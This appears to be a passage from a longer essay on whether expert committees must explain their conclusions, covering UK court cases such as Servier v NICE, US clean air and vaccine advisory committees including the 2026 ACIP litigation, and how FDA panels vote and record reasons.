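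Evans, a Cambridge historian, described less orderly ways in which committees reach a result. One member may vote against a colleague out of irritation, and a skilful chairman can arrive with the outcome already planned. Written reasons would not record either. Evans nevertheless favoured requiring them, because the protection for "academic judgement" covered prejudice and ignorance as well as honest differences of opinion. The article treated the 1993 judgment as a sign that the law might begin to ask for reasons. The court's criticisms support that reading, but the result does not.

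### A psychiatrist's second opinion

Sedley returned to his own decision nine years later, in the Court of Appeal's *Wooder, R (on the application of) v Feggetter & Anor* (2002). John Wooder was a psychiatric patient detained in a secure hospital. After the first three months of medication, the Mental Health Act 1983 allowed doctors to continue it without a detained patient's consent only if an independent doctor certified that it was appropriate. Wooder complained of very unpleasant side effects, and his solicitors asked for a period without drugs. In October 2000 the independent doctor, Dr Feggetter, examined him and certified the treatment.

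The hospital could not lawfully treat Wooder against his will without the certificate, but the statute did not require reasons for it. The first judge to consider the case thought there was nothing to explain, because a treatment was either suitable or not. On appeal, the lawyer for Feggetter and the Mental Health Act Commission compared a clinical opinion to an academic grade, which people could challenge only by attacking the reasons for it.

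The Court of Appeal held that the doctor had to give written reasons, and that the patient should see them unless this would probably cause someone serious harm. Lord Justice Brooke relied on the importance of the interest at stake, since the doctor was overriding a competent adult's wishes about his own body. The decision was no less significant for being a clinical judgement. Sedley would have reached the same result even if the comparison with academic grades had been right. He had come to suspect that the 1993 reasoning was flawed and was not sure that a court would decide that case the same way again, though he added that examiners would not have to explain every mark. Brooke thought the 1993 case might well have gone the other way even at the time.

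The day after the examination, Feggetter had sent the Commission a two-page letter. It explained that Wooder did not know enough about his illness to be a reliable witness on whether he would be dangerous without treatment, and that other patients and staff needed protection. Brooke thought that this letter and the certificate together would have served "admirably" as a statement of reasons. A doctor need only deal clearly with the points he reasonably regards as substantive, not every detail.

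Feggetter's letter stated his findings and the considerations that influenced him, but did not spell out why the risk of violence mattered more to him than the side effects. Brooke noticed this but found Feggetter's view understandable.

Brooke also mentioned some evidence that a duty to give reasons improves decisions. An essay by Sir Patrick Neill described an Australian review, ten years after the country introduced a fairly wide statutory duty, which found that the quality of decision-making had risen. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because Brooke was repeating Neill's account and did not say how the reviewers had measured quality or separated the effect of the duty from that of other changes over the decade.

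### The drug that two expert bodies judged differently

The Court of Appeal case *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2010) concerned an expert committee's rejection of a particular piece of evidence. The institute, known as NICE, recommends treatments that give the National Health Service good value for money. Servier made Protelos, a drug for osteoporosis, which weakens bones and is most common in women after the menopause. The NICE committee, made up of clinicians, academics, health administrators, industry representatives and lay members, preferred a cheaper drug, alendronate.

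Servier relied on a trial of 4,932 older women in Europe and Australia, who took either Protelos or a placebo. The company had designed it to measure fractures anywhere outside the spine. In 2001 the EMA asked for evidence about hip fractures, which the trial was too small to provide. The EMA suggested looking at the women most likely to break a hip. With its advice and approval, Servier selected 1,876 women over 74 whose hip bones had low mineral density.

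There was a sound statistical reason to look at this group. Over three years, 1.1% of the women under 74 who were taking a placebo broke a hip, against 4.4% of those aged 74 or more. A drug that prevented 36% of these fractures would prevent about 4 per 1,000 women in the younger group and 16 per 1,000 in the older one, and the larger difference is much easier to distinguish from chance.

Women in the subgroup who took Protelos had 36% fewer hip fractures than those on placebo, a relative risk of 0.64. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.41 to 0.98. The result was only just statistically significant, because the interval narrowly excluded 1, which would mean no effect. The EMA considered the evidence "sufficiently robust" and authorised the drug for preventing hip fractures.

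NICE's committee "did not accept" the subgroup result and did not explain why in its published document. It instead credited Protelos with a 15% reduction in hip fractures, based on the whole trial. The confidence interval for that figure ran from 0.61 to 1.19, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

### "Weak evidence" is not enough

Scientists have good reason to distrust subgroups that researchers choose after a trial has begun to produce results. Suppose a company tests a useless drug in 20 separate subgroups, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company reports only that subgroup, the drug appears to work. The committee's chairman, Professor Andrew Stevens, said in evidence that the weakness of such analyses was "a very elementary" point.

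Servier accepted the general point but said it did not fit these facts. The EMA had suggested this subgroup because of the women's medical risk, so it was less likely to have been found by searching through many groups for a lucky result. Researchers at Sheffield University, who assessed the evidence for NICE, had made a different criticism. They said the subgroup was not a true randomised comparison, because the trial might have balanced the drug and placebo groups overall but not within the subgroup. Servier answered in September 2005 with a table showing that the women in the subgroup who took the drug were similar at the start of the trial to those who took the placebo. In its document, the committee neither adopted the Sheffield criticism nor mentioned Servier's answer.

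Mr Justice Holman, who first heard the case, thought that the general weakness of these analyses was reason enough. He compared them to hearsay, which a judge may consider unreliable. Lady Justice Smith, in the Court of Appeal, liked the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. Hearsay is sometimes reliable, so a judge who rejects it as worthless must explain why, especially when it is central to a party's case. NICE's own guide accepted subgroup analyses that met certain conditions. The committee therefore had to say what was wrong with this one, but Smith wrote that she "cannot tell what its reasons are".

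NICE also argued in court that there was no biological reason for the drug to work better in older women. Neither the Sheffield assessment nor the committee's document had mentioned this, so Servier had no chance to answer it before the decision. Lord Justice Pill thought the argument missed the point, because older women break more hips and so the subgroup mattered whether or not the drug worked better in them.

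The EMA's conclusion did not bind NICE, and Servier did not claim otherwise. Smith and Pill both held that NICE should still explain why it disagreed with a body of similar standing. This resembles the rule in *Pfizer* that an EU institution must explain why it departs from its scientific advisers. Here, however, the duty fell on one expert body that disagreed with another. Servier conceded that NICE need not answer every argument from every participant, so the burden is much lighter than a duty to rebut every opposing report.

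Smith ordered a fresh decision from NICE, although she could have asked only for better reasons, as the Canadian court did with the Kearl panel. She did so partly because a body asked to explain an old decision may try to justify a flawed one. She also had "grave doubts" about whether NICE's original decision was rational.

NICE took its new decision within ten months of the judgment. The committee met on 20 October 2010, according to NICE's *Reconsideration of Strontium Ranelate* (2010). The documents listed in NICE's *Osteoporosis* (2010) include Servier's response to a statement of reasons and a request from NICE for clarification of that response, so the company now had reasons it could respond to. As in the Kearl case, the challengers got an explanation but the outcome did not change. WiredGov's *No change to guidance on preventing osteoporotic fracture after NICE reconsiders strontium*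 (2011) reports that NICE still recommended Protelos only for women at high risk of fracture who could not tolerate alendronate and similar drugs.

### Why NICE had to explain and the grading panel did not

The Institute of Dental Surgery was trying to establish that the Council owed it any reasons at all, whereas the appeal in *Servier* was about whether NICE had given adequate reasons. *Servier* did not overrule the 1993 case, and a court can decide whether reasons are adequate without rejecting an earlier court's answer on whether they were owed.

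The facts also made it easier to demand reasons from NICE. Servier could identify one piece of evidence, show that it mattered, and point to another expert body that had accepted it. It could also quote NICE's published guide on what such evidence should look like. The institute challenging its research grade had only a number from a panel with no agreed criteria. The less organised body had the lighter duty, which is uncomfortable because such a rule gives a committee an incentive not to write down its criteria.

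The most useful distinction is between rejecting evidence and weighing what remains, and NICE's committee did both. It rejected the subgroup analysis, then settled on a 15% reduction, which Smith described as taking a broad brush to all the evidence. She insisted on an explanation for the rejection. She also said that if NICE was entitled to treat the subgroup as unreliable, its overall estimate would be rational, even though that estimate rested on a result that was not statistically significant. The court therefore wanted specific reasons for discarding evidence but accepted a less precise account of how the committee weighed the rest.

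A research grade is mostly a judgement of the second kind, but it depends on some of the first. If the dental panel had ignored half the institute's publications as too practical, it could easily have said so. Giving that reason might also have exposed a mistake, because the Council had told panels to recognise work of direct relevance to commerce, industry and the public sector.

People who advise on releasing a product also make both kinds of judgement. A reviewer of an AI model who disregards a worrying test result because the test was badly built can say what was wrong with the test, much as NICE's committee could. Estimating how the model will behave with millions of strangers is more like grading research. The reviewer can list the evidence and say which parts mattered most, but may not be able to explain why it shows the model is "safe enough" rather than "nearly safe enough".

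### How much of the 1993 decision survives

Planning law has since weakened the 1993 decision further. In *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017), a council's elected committee approved a football stadium on protected Green Belt land against its planning officer's advice and without giving reasons. According to the blog Public Law for Everyone, the Court of Appeal required reasons although it accepted that the approval was not aberrant. Lord Justice Sales thought it enough that the approval appeared to contradict the local plan or the policy of protecting the Green Belt. Lord Justice Elias emphasised local people's lasting interest in their surroundings.

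Elias also gave weight to the fact that the committee had rejected its adviser's recommendation, according to *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council and Another*, a summary of the judgment. Readers can usually assume that elected members who follow a detailed report agreed with its reasoning, but nobody knows the reasoning of members who reject it.

Elias was attracted to a general rule that public bodies should give reasons unless their reasoning is intelligible without them, but he did not adopt it, preferring to let the law develop case by case. The dental institute would have had a strong claim under such a rule, since nobody can work out from "level 2" why a panel chose it.

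Later in 2017, the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* that there is still no general duty to give reasons, citing the 1993 case. It also upheld the reasoning in *Oakley*, according to Estates Gazette's *Duty to give reasons*. The dental case therefore remains good authority that the duty has limits. But its narrow definition of the exceptions now carries much less weight, and two of the judges in *Wooder*, one of whom had written the dental judgment, doubted its result. No court in these cases ordered anyone to explain an academic grade.

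In *Dover*, the UK Supreme Court also held that reasons must leave no genuine doubt about what the authority decided and why, and that the content of the duty to give reasons should not in principle depend on the procedure. It did not accept a lower court's view that a planning authority need not give reasons for rejecting objections because it was not deciding a formal dispute between two parties. Australia's High Court had used a similar argument to excuse medical panels from answering a worker's own doctor. Reasons can still be short under *Dover*. A committee that accepts its officers' report may need to add nothing, and one that rejects it can normally explain only where it disagrees.

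### What a graded department could have been told

The 1993 court suggested agreeing criteria first, and an explanation of a grade becomes much easier to write once a panel has them. An invented panel might report:

> We judged the work on originality, rigour and influence. All members considered the laboratory studies of filling materials rigorous. Most of the clinical studies had no comparison group, so we gave them little weight. Five members chose level 2. The other two chose level 3 because they thought the laboratory work was influential enough to outweigh the weaker clinical studies.

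The institute could check whether its clinical studies really had no comparison groups and ask whether a dentistry panel should expect them. It would also know what to improve before the next assessment. The explanation does not show why five members weighed the two bodies of work differently from the other two members, and perhaps they could not have said why. An outsider can still see what the members disagreed about and that the disagreement was fairly narrow.

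Having to give such an explanation may do some harm, because members who know that they must write about comparison groups may attend too much to features that are easy to describe and too little to the quality that an experienced reader recognises at once. The judges in these cases considered whether experts could explain their conclusions and whether they should have to, but not whether having to explain makes the conclusions worse. As a precaution, each member could record a grade before the discussion and drafting begin. If the final grades differ, the panel can ask whether the arguments improved its judgement or led it to favour whatever was easiest to put into words.

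## Clean air and vaccine advice in the United States

English judges decide case by case whether fairness requires an expert body to explain its conclusions. The United States has a general statute, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, but it mostly governs membership and public access to committees' work. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and the functions the committee must perform. The committee must normally announce its meetings and hold them in public, keep detailed minutes, and let people read its reports and working papers.

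The minutes must record what the members discussed and what they concluded. The Act does not require the committee to explain its conclusions, so a committee can comply by meeting in public, voting and writing down the result. The Act does require the President to tell Congress, within a year after a presidential committee publishes a report, what he proposes to do about its recommendations or why he will do nothing.

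For air pollution, Congress has added a stronger duty, requiring the agency to explain any important departure from its scientists' advice. The expert committee on vaccines adopted its own written method for giving reasons and could also set it aside.

### Air pollution limits

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for common air pollutants and reviews each limit every five years. A "primary" limit must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. In 1977 Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee to review the limits and recommend changes. The EPA does not have to follow the committee's recommendations, but if a rule differs from them "in any important respect", the agency must publish its reasons.

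In *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that Congress wanted the clean air committee's views to help judges as well as the agency. In the Midland case, by contrast, the Supreme Court had treated the reactor committee's letter as written mainly for the Commission. Two disputes show how much the clean air committee's role in helping courts can matter.

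| | Fine particles (2006 rule) | Ozone (2008 rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous limit | 15 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over a year | 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours |
| Committee's recommendation | 13 to 14 | 0.060 to 0.070 |
| EPA's limit | 15 | 0.075 |
| Court's ruling | The EPA had not explained itself adequately and had to reconsider. | The EPA's explanation was sufficient. |

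### Fine particles in Phoenix

When the EPA proposed to keep the annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic meter, the committee objected that studies of Phoenix, Santa Clara County and eight Canadian cities had linked short-term exposure to ill health where the annual average was below that limit.

The EPA was also tightening its daily limit to 35 micrograms per cubic meter, and thought this would deal with short-term exposure. The committee answered that some cities have fairly high pollution all year but rarely exceed 35. A hypothetical city with 14.5 micrograms per cubic meter every day would meet both of the EPA's limits, but the committee's annual limit would require it to reduce its pollution.

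In its final rule, the EPA did not dispute the committee's account of the studies, but said only that it was "more appropriate" to use them for the daily limit. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that this did not adequately explain why the agency had rejected the committee's recommendation.

The EPA had also predicted that reducing pollution on the worst days would reduce it on ordinary days, as had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. But according to the study it cited, controls on other pollutants had probably caused the improvement there. The prediction also did not apply to a city that already met the daily limit, since it would not have to reduce pollution on its worst days. The agency's lawyers offered a further argument in court, but under *Chenery* the judges refused to consider it.

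The judges also refused to consider another letter that the committee sent the EPA on 29 September 2006, shortly after the head of the agency signed the rule. A committee that wants judges to weigh an objection has to make it before the agency decides.

The EPA's own staff had also favoured stricter limits than the agency chose. *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009), a post about the judgment from the law blog Legal Planet, remarks on how much weight the judges gave to the outside advisers and the staff even though political appointees had overruled them.

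### Science or policy at 0.070

In October 2006 a panel of 23 scientists unanimously recommended an ozone limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million. The following March they wrote that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 0.070. The EPA chose 0.075, arguing that the benefits of a lower limit were increasingly uncertain, that the panel's advice appeared to mix science with policy, and that choosing a level was a policy judgement for the head of the agency.

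The evidence was thinnest where the EPA and the committee disagreed. In the most direct experiments, a researcher named Adams had 30 volunteers breathe ozone at several concentrations, including 0.08 and 0.06 parts per million but nothing in between. At the lower level, at most six of them lost 10% or more of their lung function, a loss the EPA considers harmful to people with asthma. One of the committee's advisers called the number of data points "pitiful". Population studies had found more illness at low ozone levels, but the EPA doubted that they could separate the effect of ozone from that of other pollutants.

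The D.C. Circuit criticized the EPA's explanation. The agency had referred in general terms to growing uncertainty below 0.075 and had made no finding about 0.070. The judges wrote that this would have been "unacceptable" if the panel had concluded that ozone at 0.070 was likely to harm people. But they could not tell whether it had, because the panel had called the evidence overwhelming while also acknowledging scientific uncertainty about the level that would fully protect health.

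On the court's reasoning, what the EPA had to say in reply depended on what kind of claim the panel was making. The panel might have written any of these sentences:

- "Ozone at 0.070 harms some children with asthma." The EPA would then have had to give a scientific reason for disagreeing, or accept the finding and explain its choice on policy grounds, for example by saying that the harm was too mild to count as adverse.
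- "The studies are uncertain, but in our scientific judgement harm at 0.070 is likely." The EPA would still have owed a scientific answer. The court said it must "respond in kind" to scientific judgement, which is close to the *Pfizer* rule in EU law.
- "We do not know whether 0.070 is harmful, but we recommend it as a margin of safety." The EPA could then have answered that it preferred a smaller margin and explained why.

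The panel's letters were compatible with all of these claims. The judges assumed that the panel had made the last kind, and they deferred to the EPA on a question of policy.

The judgment says that the committee "must be precise about the basis for its recommendations", but no one can enforce this duty. The court did not send the letters back or order the committee to clarify them, so the ruling is consistent with *Vermont Yankee*. Instead, the committee lost influence because the EPA had less to answer.

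The court's decision was hard on the panel. The EPA had noticed that the panel's advice seemed to mix science and policy, and it had 17 months between the first letter and the final rule to ask which parts were which. The agency never had to ask, and it benefited from the ambiguity. The statute requires the EPA to explain itself, so a court could reasonably have expected the agency to try to resolve an obvious doubt before relying on that doubt.

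The ruling may also tempt advisers to present a preference for caution as a scientific finding. Twenty-three experts who want a strict limit now know that "harm is likely at 0.070" binds the agency much more tightly than "we would be safer at 0.070", so they may claim more certainty than data from 30 volunteers can support. A panel can avoid both problems by stating its scientific finding and its preferred margin of safety in separate sentences, and saying how confident it is in the finding.

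### Why one explanation failed and the other survived

The comparison between the two cases is imperfect. In the fine-particle case, the EPA's reasoning had gaps that a court might have found without the committee's help. The judges also faulted the agency for too hastily dismissing research on the lungs of children in southern California, which the committee had not mentioned. Still, the committee had made a specific argument, so the judges could check whether the EPA had answered it. On ozone, the committee had given them a range of numbers and the word "overwhelming". An agency can more easily set advice aside lawfully when the advisers have not explained it.

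The EPA lost the other half of the ozone case, which concerned the "secondary" limit. The Clean Air Act requires this limit to protect things other than human health, including crops and forests. Nearly all the panel's members wanted it to be based on the ozone that plants absorb over a whole season, because damage to vegetation accumulates. They recommended a level between 7 and 15 ppm-hours, a unit that combines concentration with time. The EPA agreed that a seasonal measure made more biological sense, but it set the same eight-hour limit for plants as for people. It justified this partly by showing that its limit would protect plants about as well as a seasonal limit of 21 ppm-hours, which was above the panel's range.

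The court sent this limit back because the EPA had not done its job of determining how much protection plants needed. The panel had said clearly what was wrong with an eight-hour limit, but the court did not decide whether the EPA had answered the panel.

The D.C. Circuit still cites the *Mississippi* judgment for the duty to explain departures, as in a later opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, on the fine-particle limits that the EPA adopted in 2020 and 2024.

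### Should agencies follow the majority?

Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, argued more generally in *The Parliament of the Experts* (2009) that when a panel of experts answers a factual question, the agency should adopt the majority's view or give a good reason for not doing so. Officials who are not scientists have little basis for preferring the minority's reading of the studies, but they may have good reason to doubt the panel, for instance if its members share a financial interest or have all followed one influential colleague.

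The jury theorem is an old statistical argument for trusting a majority. Suppose a panel has seven members, and each has a 65% chance of being right about whether a pollutant causes asthma attacks. If they judge independently, the chance that at least four of them are right is about 80%. An official who overrules them therefore needs better information than one more expert with the same 65% record could provide.

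The calculation depends on both assumptions. If all seven members rely on the same flawed study, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the majority may be no more reliable than one member. If the study misleads them so badly that each is right only 35% of the time, the majority of seven independent votes is right about 20% of the time. The panel's reasons help an agency judge which situation it is in, because seven members who reach the same answer from different evidence deserve more trust than seven who cite the same paper.

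The main objection to Vermeule's proposal is that expert panels rarely answer purely factual questions. Whether ozone at 0.070 reduces children's lung function is a factual question, but how large a margin of safety the country should pay for has no right answer in the same sense, and a majority of toxicologists has no special authority to decide it. Vermeule's rule allows for this by covering only matters of fact, but an agency can apply it only if the panel has separated the facts from everything else, which the ozone panel had not done.

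Giving weight to a panel's majority view also gives a minister more reason to appoint members who will vote the way the minister wants. The proposal assumes that members were chosen for their knowledge, and American courts have been arguing since 2025 about how far they can require that.

### How the vaccine committee explained itself

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should have and when. It advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, whose director decides whether to adopt the recommendations. The committee votes in public, as do the expert committees that advise on drugs and medical devices.

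In 2018 the committee adopted a written method called the Evidence to Recommendations framework. Staff assess how reliable the studies are, then set out the evidence on a fixed series of questions: how serious the disease is, how the vaccine's benefits compare with its harms, how much the people concerned value those effects, whether patients and doctors would accept the recommendation, what it would cost, how it would affect health inequalities, and whether clinics could carry it out. The CDC publishes the answers, so readers can see the reasons for a recommendation, even though the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not require the committee to give them.

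The questions also separate science from policy. For the dose of hepatitis B vaccine that American hospitals have long given newborns, the number of infections prevented and the side effects belong under benefits and harms. When the mother has tested negative for the virus, how much weight to give parents who would rather wait is a question of values. If the committee recommended delay, a CDC director could see whether it had found a new risk or had given more weight to parental choice. The EPA and the judges could not make that distinction from the ozone panel's letters.

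The framework cannot make members weigh the answers well, and a committee could fill in every heading to support a conclusion it had already reached. But using the same headings each time makes a missing or weak answer easy to spot.

### New members and their votes

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee and appointed new ones. He cited the old members' financial ties to drug companies, according to the tdefender article *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags*. The group behind the article is trying to join the litigation to challenge the vaccine schedule.

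The new committee used the framework unevenly from its first meeting, later that month. It had a framework analysis when it recommended an antibody that protects infants from respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections, but not when it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative with mercury in it. A vaccine critic from outside the CDC gave the main presentation on thimerosal.

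In September 2025 the committee stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccination broadly and left it to individual decisions. In December it ended its recommendation that all newborns receive the hepatitis B vaccine. If the mother had tested negative, parents were to decide with a doctor whether to give the birth dose.

People can watch recordings of these meetings, but they still have to guess which remarks the majority relied on.

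The CDC made the next large change without involving the committee. On 5 January 2026 it cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11, as counted by History of Vaccines, an educational site.

### A ruling about membership

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups were already suing Kennedy over changes to COVID-19 recommendations, and extended their case to cover the later events. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, issued a preliminary order in their favour. The order suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and every vote of the new committee, according to the American Association of Immunologists' *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026).

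*US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Murphy concluded Kennedy had probably not complied with the Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance requirement and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. According to History of Vaccines, Murphy found that only about six of 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines.

News reports differ on whether the dismissal of the old members was also a probable violation. CIDRAP's *Vaccine lawsuit against Kennedy could reach Supreme Court*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes it as one. The order fits the other account better, since it blocked new appointees but did not reinstate the old members.

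The medical groups had also claimed that the government's changes were "arbitrary and capricious", which can include a failure to give reasons. Yet people on both sides describe the result in terms of membership and procedure. AzPHA, Arizona's public health association, welcomes the order in *Issues a Preliminary Injunction* and emphasises that Kennedy had bypassed the committee. Siri, a lawyer who is highly critical of the Academy, says in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the schedule was blocked for the same reason, because the CDC had to consult the committee and had not. Siri explains that the votes did not stand because the judge had suspended the members who cast them.

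So the ruling did not depend on missing reasons. The statutes probably help to explain this. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees to be balanced but not to explain their conclusions, so a balanced committee that voted without giving any reasons would have complied with it. *Vermont Yankee* discourages courts from adding a requirement to give reasons. A vote by the suspended members would not have stood even if they had answered every question in the framework.

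### The government's case

The government appealed on 29 April (US District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *Defendants Notice of Appeal*, 2026). It challenged only the suspension of the 13 members, not the rulings on the schedule and the votes. In June, Woodward and Zorn asked the appeals court to move quickly, complaining that a single judge had frozen the national immunisation system (*Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, 2026). Matthew Zorn, a government lawyer, told the appeals court on 6 October that the committee could not meet because the courts might block any new appointments too.

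Some of the government's objections are strong. Malone and Malone point out in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that new administrations have replaced whole committees before. In 2021 President Biden's EPA administrator removed every member of the clean air committee, which had earlier advised on ozone. Some of the dismissed members sued, claiming that the new membership was unbalanced, and a federal district court rejected the claims. Kennedy had appointed Robert Malone to the vaccine committee, so Malone is not a neutral commentator, but the precedent is relevant. It supports a secretary's power to dismiss advisers, but gives less support to choosing successors without the necessary expertise, which was Murphy's complaint.

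Retsef Levi, another of Kennedy's appointees, asked how a judge could assess experts' qualifications. A judge can see whether someone's career has involved vaccines without understanding immunology, much as the European judges in *Artegodan* could check whether four documents supported a claim. It is harder to decide how much experience is enough, or which points of view a balanced committee needs. The record may also have been one-sided, since Siri says the government filed no statements or CVs showing what its appointees had done.

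The appeals judges were sceptical of the order for other reasons. In a hearing quoted in Malone and Malone's *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, Judge William Kayatta asked whether the Academy would be harmed if the suspended members met and recommended exactly what the Academy wanted. Its lawyer, Andrew Pincus, said it would, because the committee would still be unbalanced. Accepting that argument would mean protecting the quality of the advice for its own sake, but federal courts normally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury.

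Another judge, Joshua Dunlap, asked which "final agency action" Murphy had reviewed. The census report in *Franklin* escaped review because it was not a final action. The Academy cited a possible exception, the Vaccines for Children programme, which pays for vaccines for children whose families might not be able to afford them. If a committee vote by itself changes what the programme covers, it resembles the biological opinion in *Bennett*, which would be a reason to review the vote, though not necessarily to review who sits on the committee.

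The judges also asked where Murphy got the power to suspend the appointments. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court "postpone" the date an agency's action takes effect, but these members had already taken their seats. Chief Judge David Barron complained that the order gave no explanation of why the law authorised or justified blocking the appointments. This was the most direct criticism of missing reasons at the hearing, and it concerned Murphy's order rather than the committee's votes.

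The government's claim of urgency is weaker. It waited six weeks to appeal and another six to ask for a faster timetable, and Siri says it never asked the courts to put the order on hold in the meantime. Siri also argues that Kennedy could have appointed a new committee at any time. Zorn replied that any new committee would be "right back in court". That fear is understandable, but a committee with more experienced members would have had a much better chance of surviving a legal challenge.

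The appeals court had not ruled by mid-November 2026. Jaxen, a commentator hostile to the order, reports in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* that the committee has cancelled three meetings and scheduled its next for 24 to 26 February 2027. The CDC asked for nominations for new members at the end of October. If the government wins, Kennedy's 13 appointees can return, but the old votes and the January schedule will remain suspended while the case continues. Whoever sits on the committee will still have no statutory duty to use the framework.

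## Votes of the US drug and device committees

Congress never required the vaccine committee to give reasons, but it did require them from some of the panels that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices in the United States. But panel members who vote the same way often disagree about why, so a panel may have no shared reasons to report.

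American law puts medical devices in three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, class II devices also need special controls such as performance standards, and class III devices generally need the FDA's approval before a company can sell them. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* requires a panel that recommends a class to summarize its reasons and the data and to list the device's risks to health. Some older types of implant and life-supporting device go into class III by default, and a panel that recommends a lower class for one of them must explain why.

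Panels also review applications to sell class III devices. The U.S. Code requires them to send the FDA "the reasons or basis for the recommendation", and the FDA must give its own reasons if it decides differently. But under federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a panel can meet its duty with a transcript of the meeting signed by the chair. Such a transcript contains every remark without identifying which ones led to the recommendation.

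For drug committees, the duty comes from a regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Advice and recommendations in writing* provides that a committee's advice on a drug is "ordinarily" a written report stating the basis for the advice, and that the approved minutes can serve as the report. So the rules for drug and device committees differ less than the device statute suggests.

Drug committees discuss the evidence in public and vote on questions that FDA staff have written. Members then usually explain their votes one by one. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) advises against secret ballots because each opinion should be identified with the expert who holds it. It also describes the voting results as a way to gauge the committee's "collective view".

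### When the majorities conflict

Suppose three members are considering a drug, and all agree that the FDA should approve it only if it is both effective and safe.

| Member | Effective? | Safe? | Approve? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | Yes | Yes | Yes | The trial showed a clear benefit, and the side effects were mild. |
| Liver specialist | Yes | No | No | The drug works, but two patients had liver failure. |
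| Statistician | No | Yes | No | I see no danger, but the benefit could be due to chance. |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | |

This is the doctrinal paradox, as in the research grade example, but here a company has to decide what to do next. A secretary who must give one set of reasons could write "The committee found the drug effective and safe and recommends against approval", which is accurate but makes no sense. "The committee has outstanding concerns" is safer, but about as unhelpful to the company as "other problems" was in the Midland letter.

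The three separate explanations are much more useful than the vote on approval or a joint statement, because only they show that the company needs to satisfy just one of the two critics. Either a second trial that convinced the statistician or a study showing that the drug does not harm the liver would change the vote to 2–1 in favour.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised the puzzle in a 2002 paper and called it the discursive dilemma. They proved that no method of combining members' opinions can guarantee that a committee's judgements are consistent with each other if the method accepts any consistent views the members hold, gives every member equal weight and treats every question in the same way.

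One remedy is for the committee to vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow, in which case it would recommend approving the drug in the table. Another is to vote only on approval, in which case it would recommend rejecting the drug. The choice affects how often a committee makes mistakes. Suppose each of three members has an 80% chance of being right on each question, independently of the others. A majority will be right on any one question about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896).

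| | Vote on the premises | Vote on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of backing a drug that is effective and safe | 80% | 70% |
| Chance of backing a drug that is effective but unsafe | 9% | 7% |

When members vote on the premises, the committee backs more of the good drugs and slightly more of the dangerous ones. Members also have a reason to misstate their views. The liver specialist could block a drug she considers dangerous by voting that it doesn't work, since that would turn the majority on effectiveness against it. The committee's reasons would then be consistent, but one of them would be false.

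The third remedy is to publish separate statements, which the FDA roughly does by having members explain their votes individually. The committee then has no single line of reasoning, but this matters less for an advisory committee than for a court, because the FDA still has to make the decision and can weigh the liver failures and the statistics itself.

The wording of the FDA's questions can also hide members' reasons. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) lists several votes on drugs that the agency later approved. In one question, the FDA asked whether the "efficacy, safety and risk-benefit profile" of Zohydro, a long-acting opioid, supported approval. Eleven members voted no, two voted yes and one abstained, but the tally doesn't show which of the three criteria the no voters thought the drug failed. For the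 cancer drug olaparib, the FDA asked whether the results supported accelerated approval or whether it should wait for another trial. Eleven members answered "no" to this either/or question, presumably meaning that the FDA should wait.

The agency did better with eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. It asked separately whether the drug produced enough of a muscle protein to make a benefit reasonably likely (5 yes, 8 no) and whether the clinical results were substantial evidence that it worked (3 yes, 7 no, 3 abstentions). Readers could at least see that members doubted both.

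### Agreeing on the result but not the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people can often agree on a result without agreeing on why it is right, and that this helps them act together despite deep disagreements. The liver specialist and the statistician have what he calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". If they had to sign joint reasons for voting no, they would first have to agree on what is wrong with the drug, although each already has a sufficient reason to oppose it. They might run out of time, or settle on wording vague enough to cover both views. Or one might give way to the other, and the FDA would not learn of that member's concern.

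Still, the argument they avoided might have been useful. The statistician might have shown that the liver failures were no more common than in untreated patients, or learned from the specialist that the benefit was larger than it looked. Agreement on one result also gives little guidance for the next case, because a company developing a similar drug cannot tell what standard the committee applied. A sensible rule would require members to state any reasons they share and to give the rest separately. The EU medicines committee must record the grounds of members who disagree with the majority, but that rule doesn't reveal when members of the majority have different reasons, which is the problem in the table.

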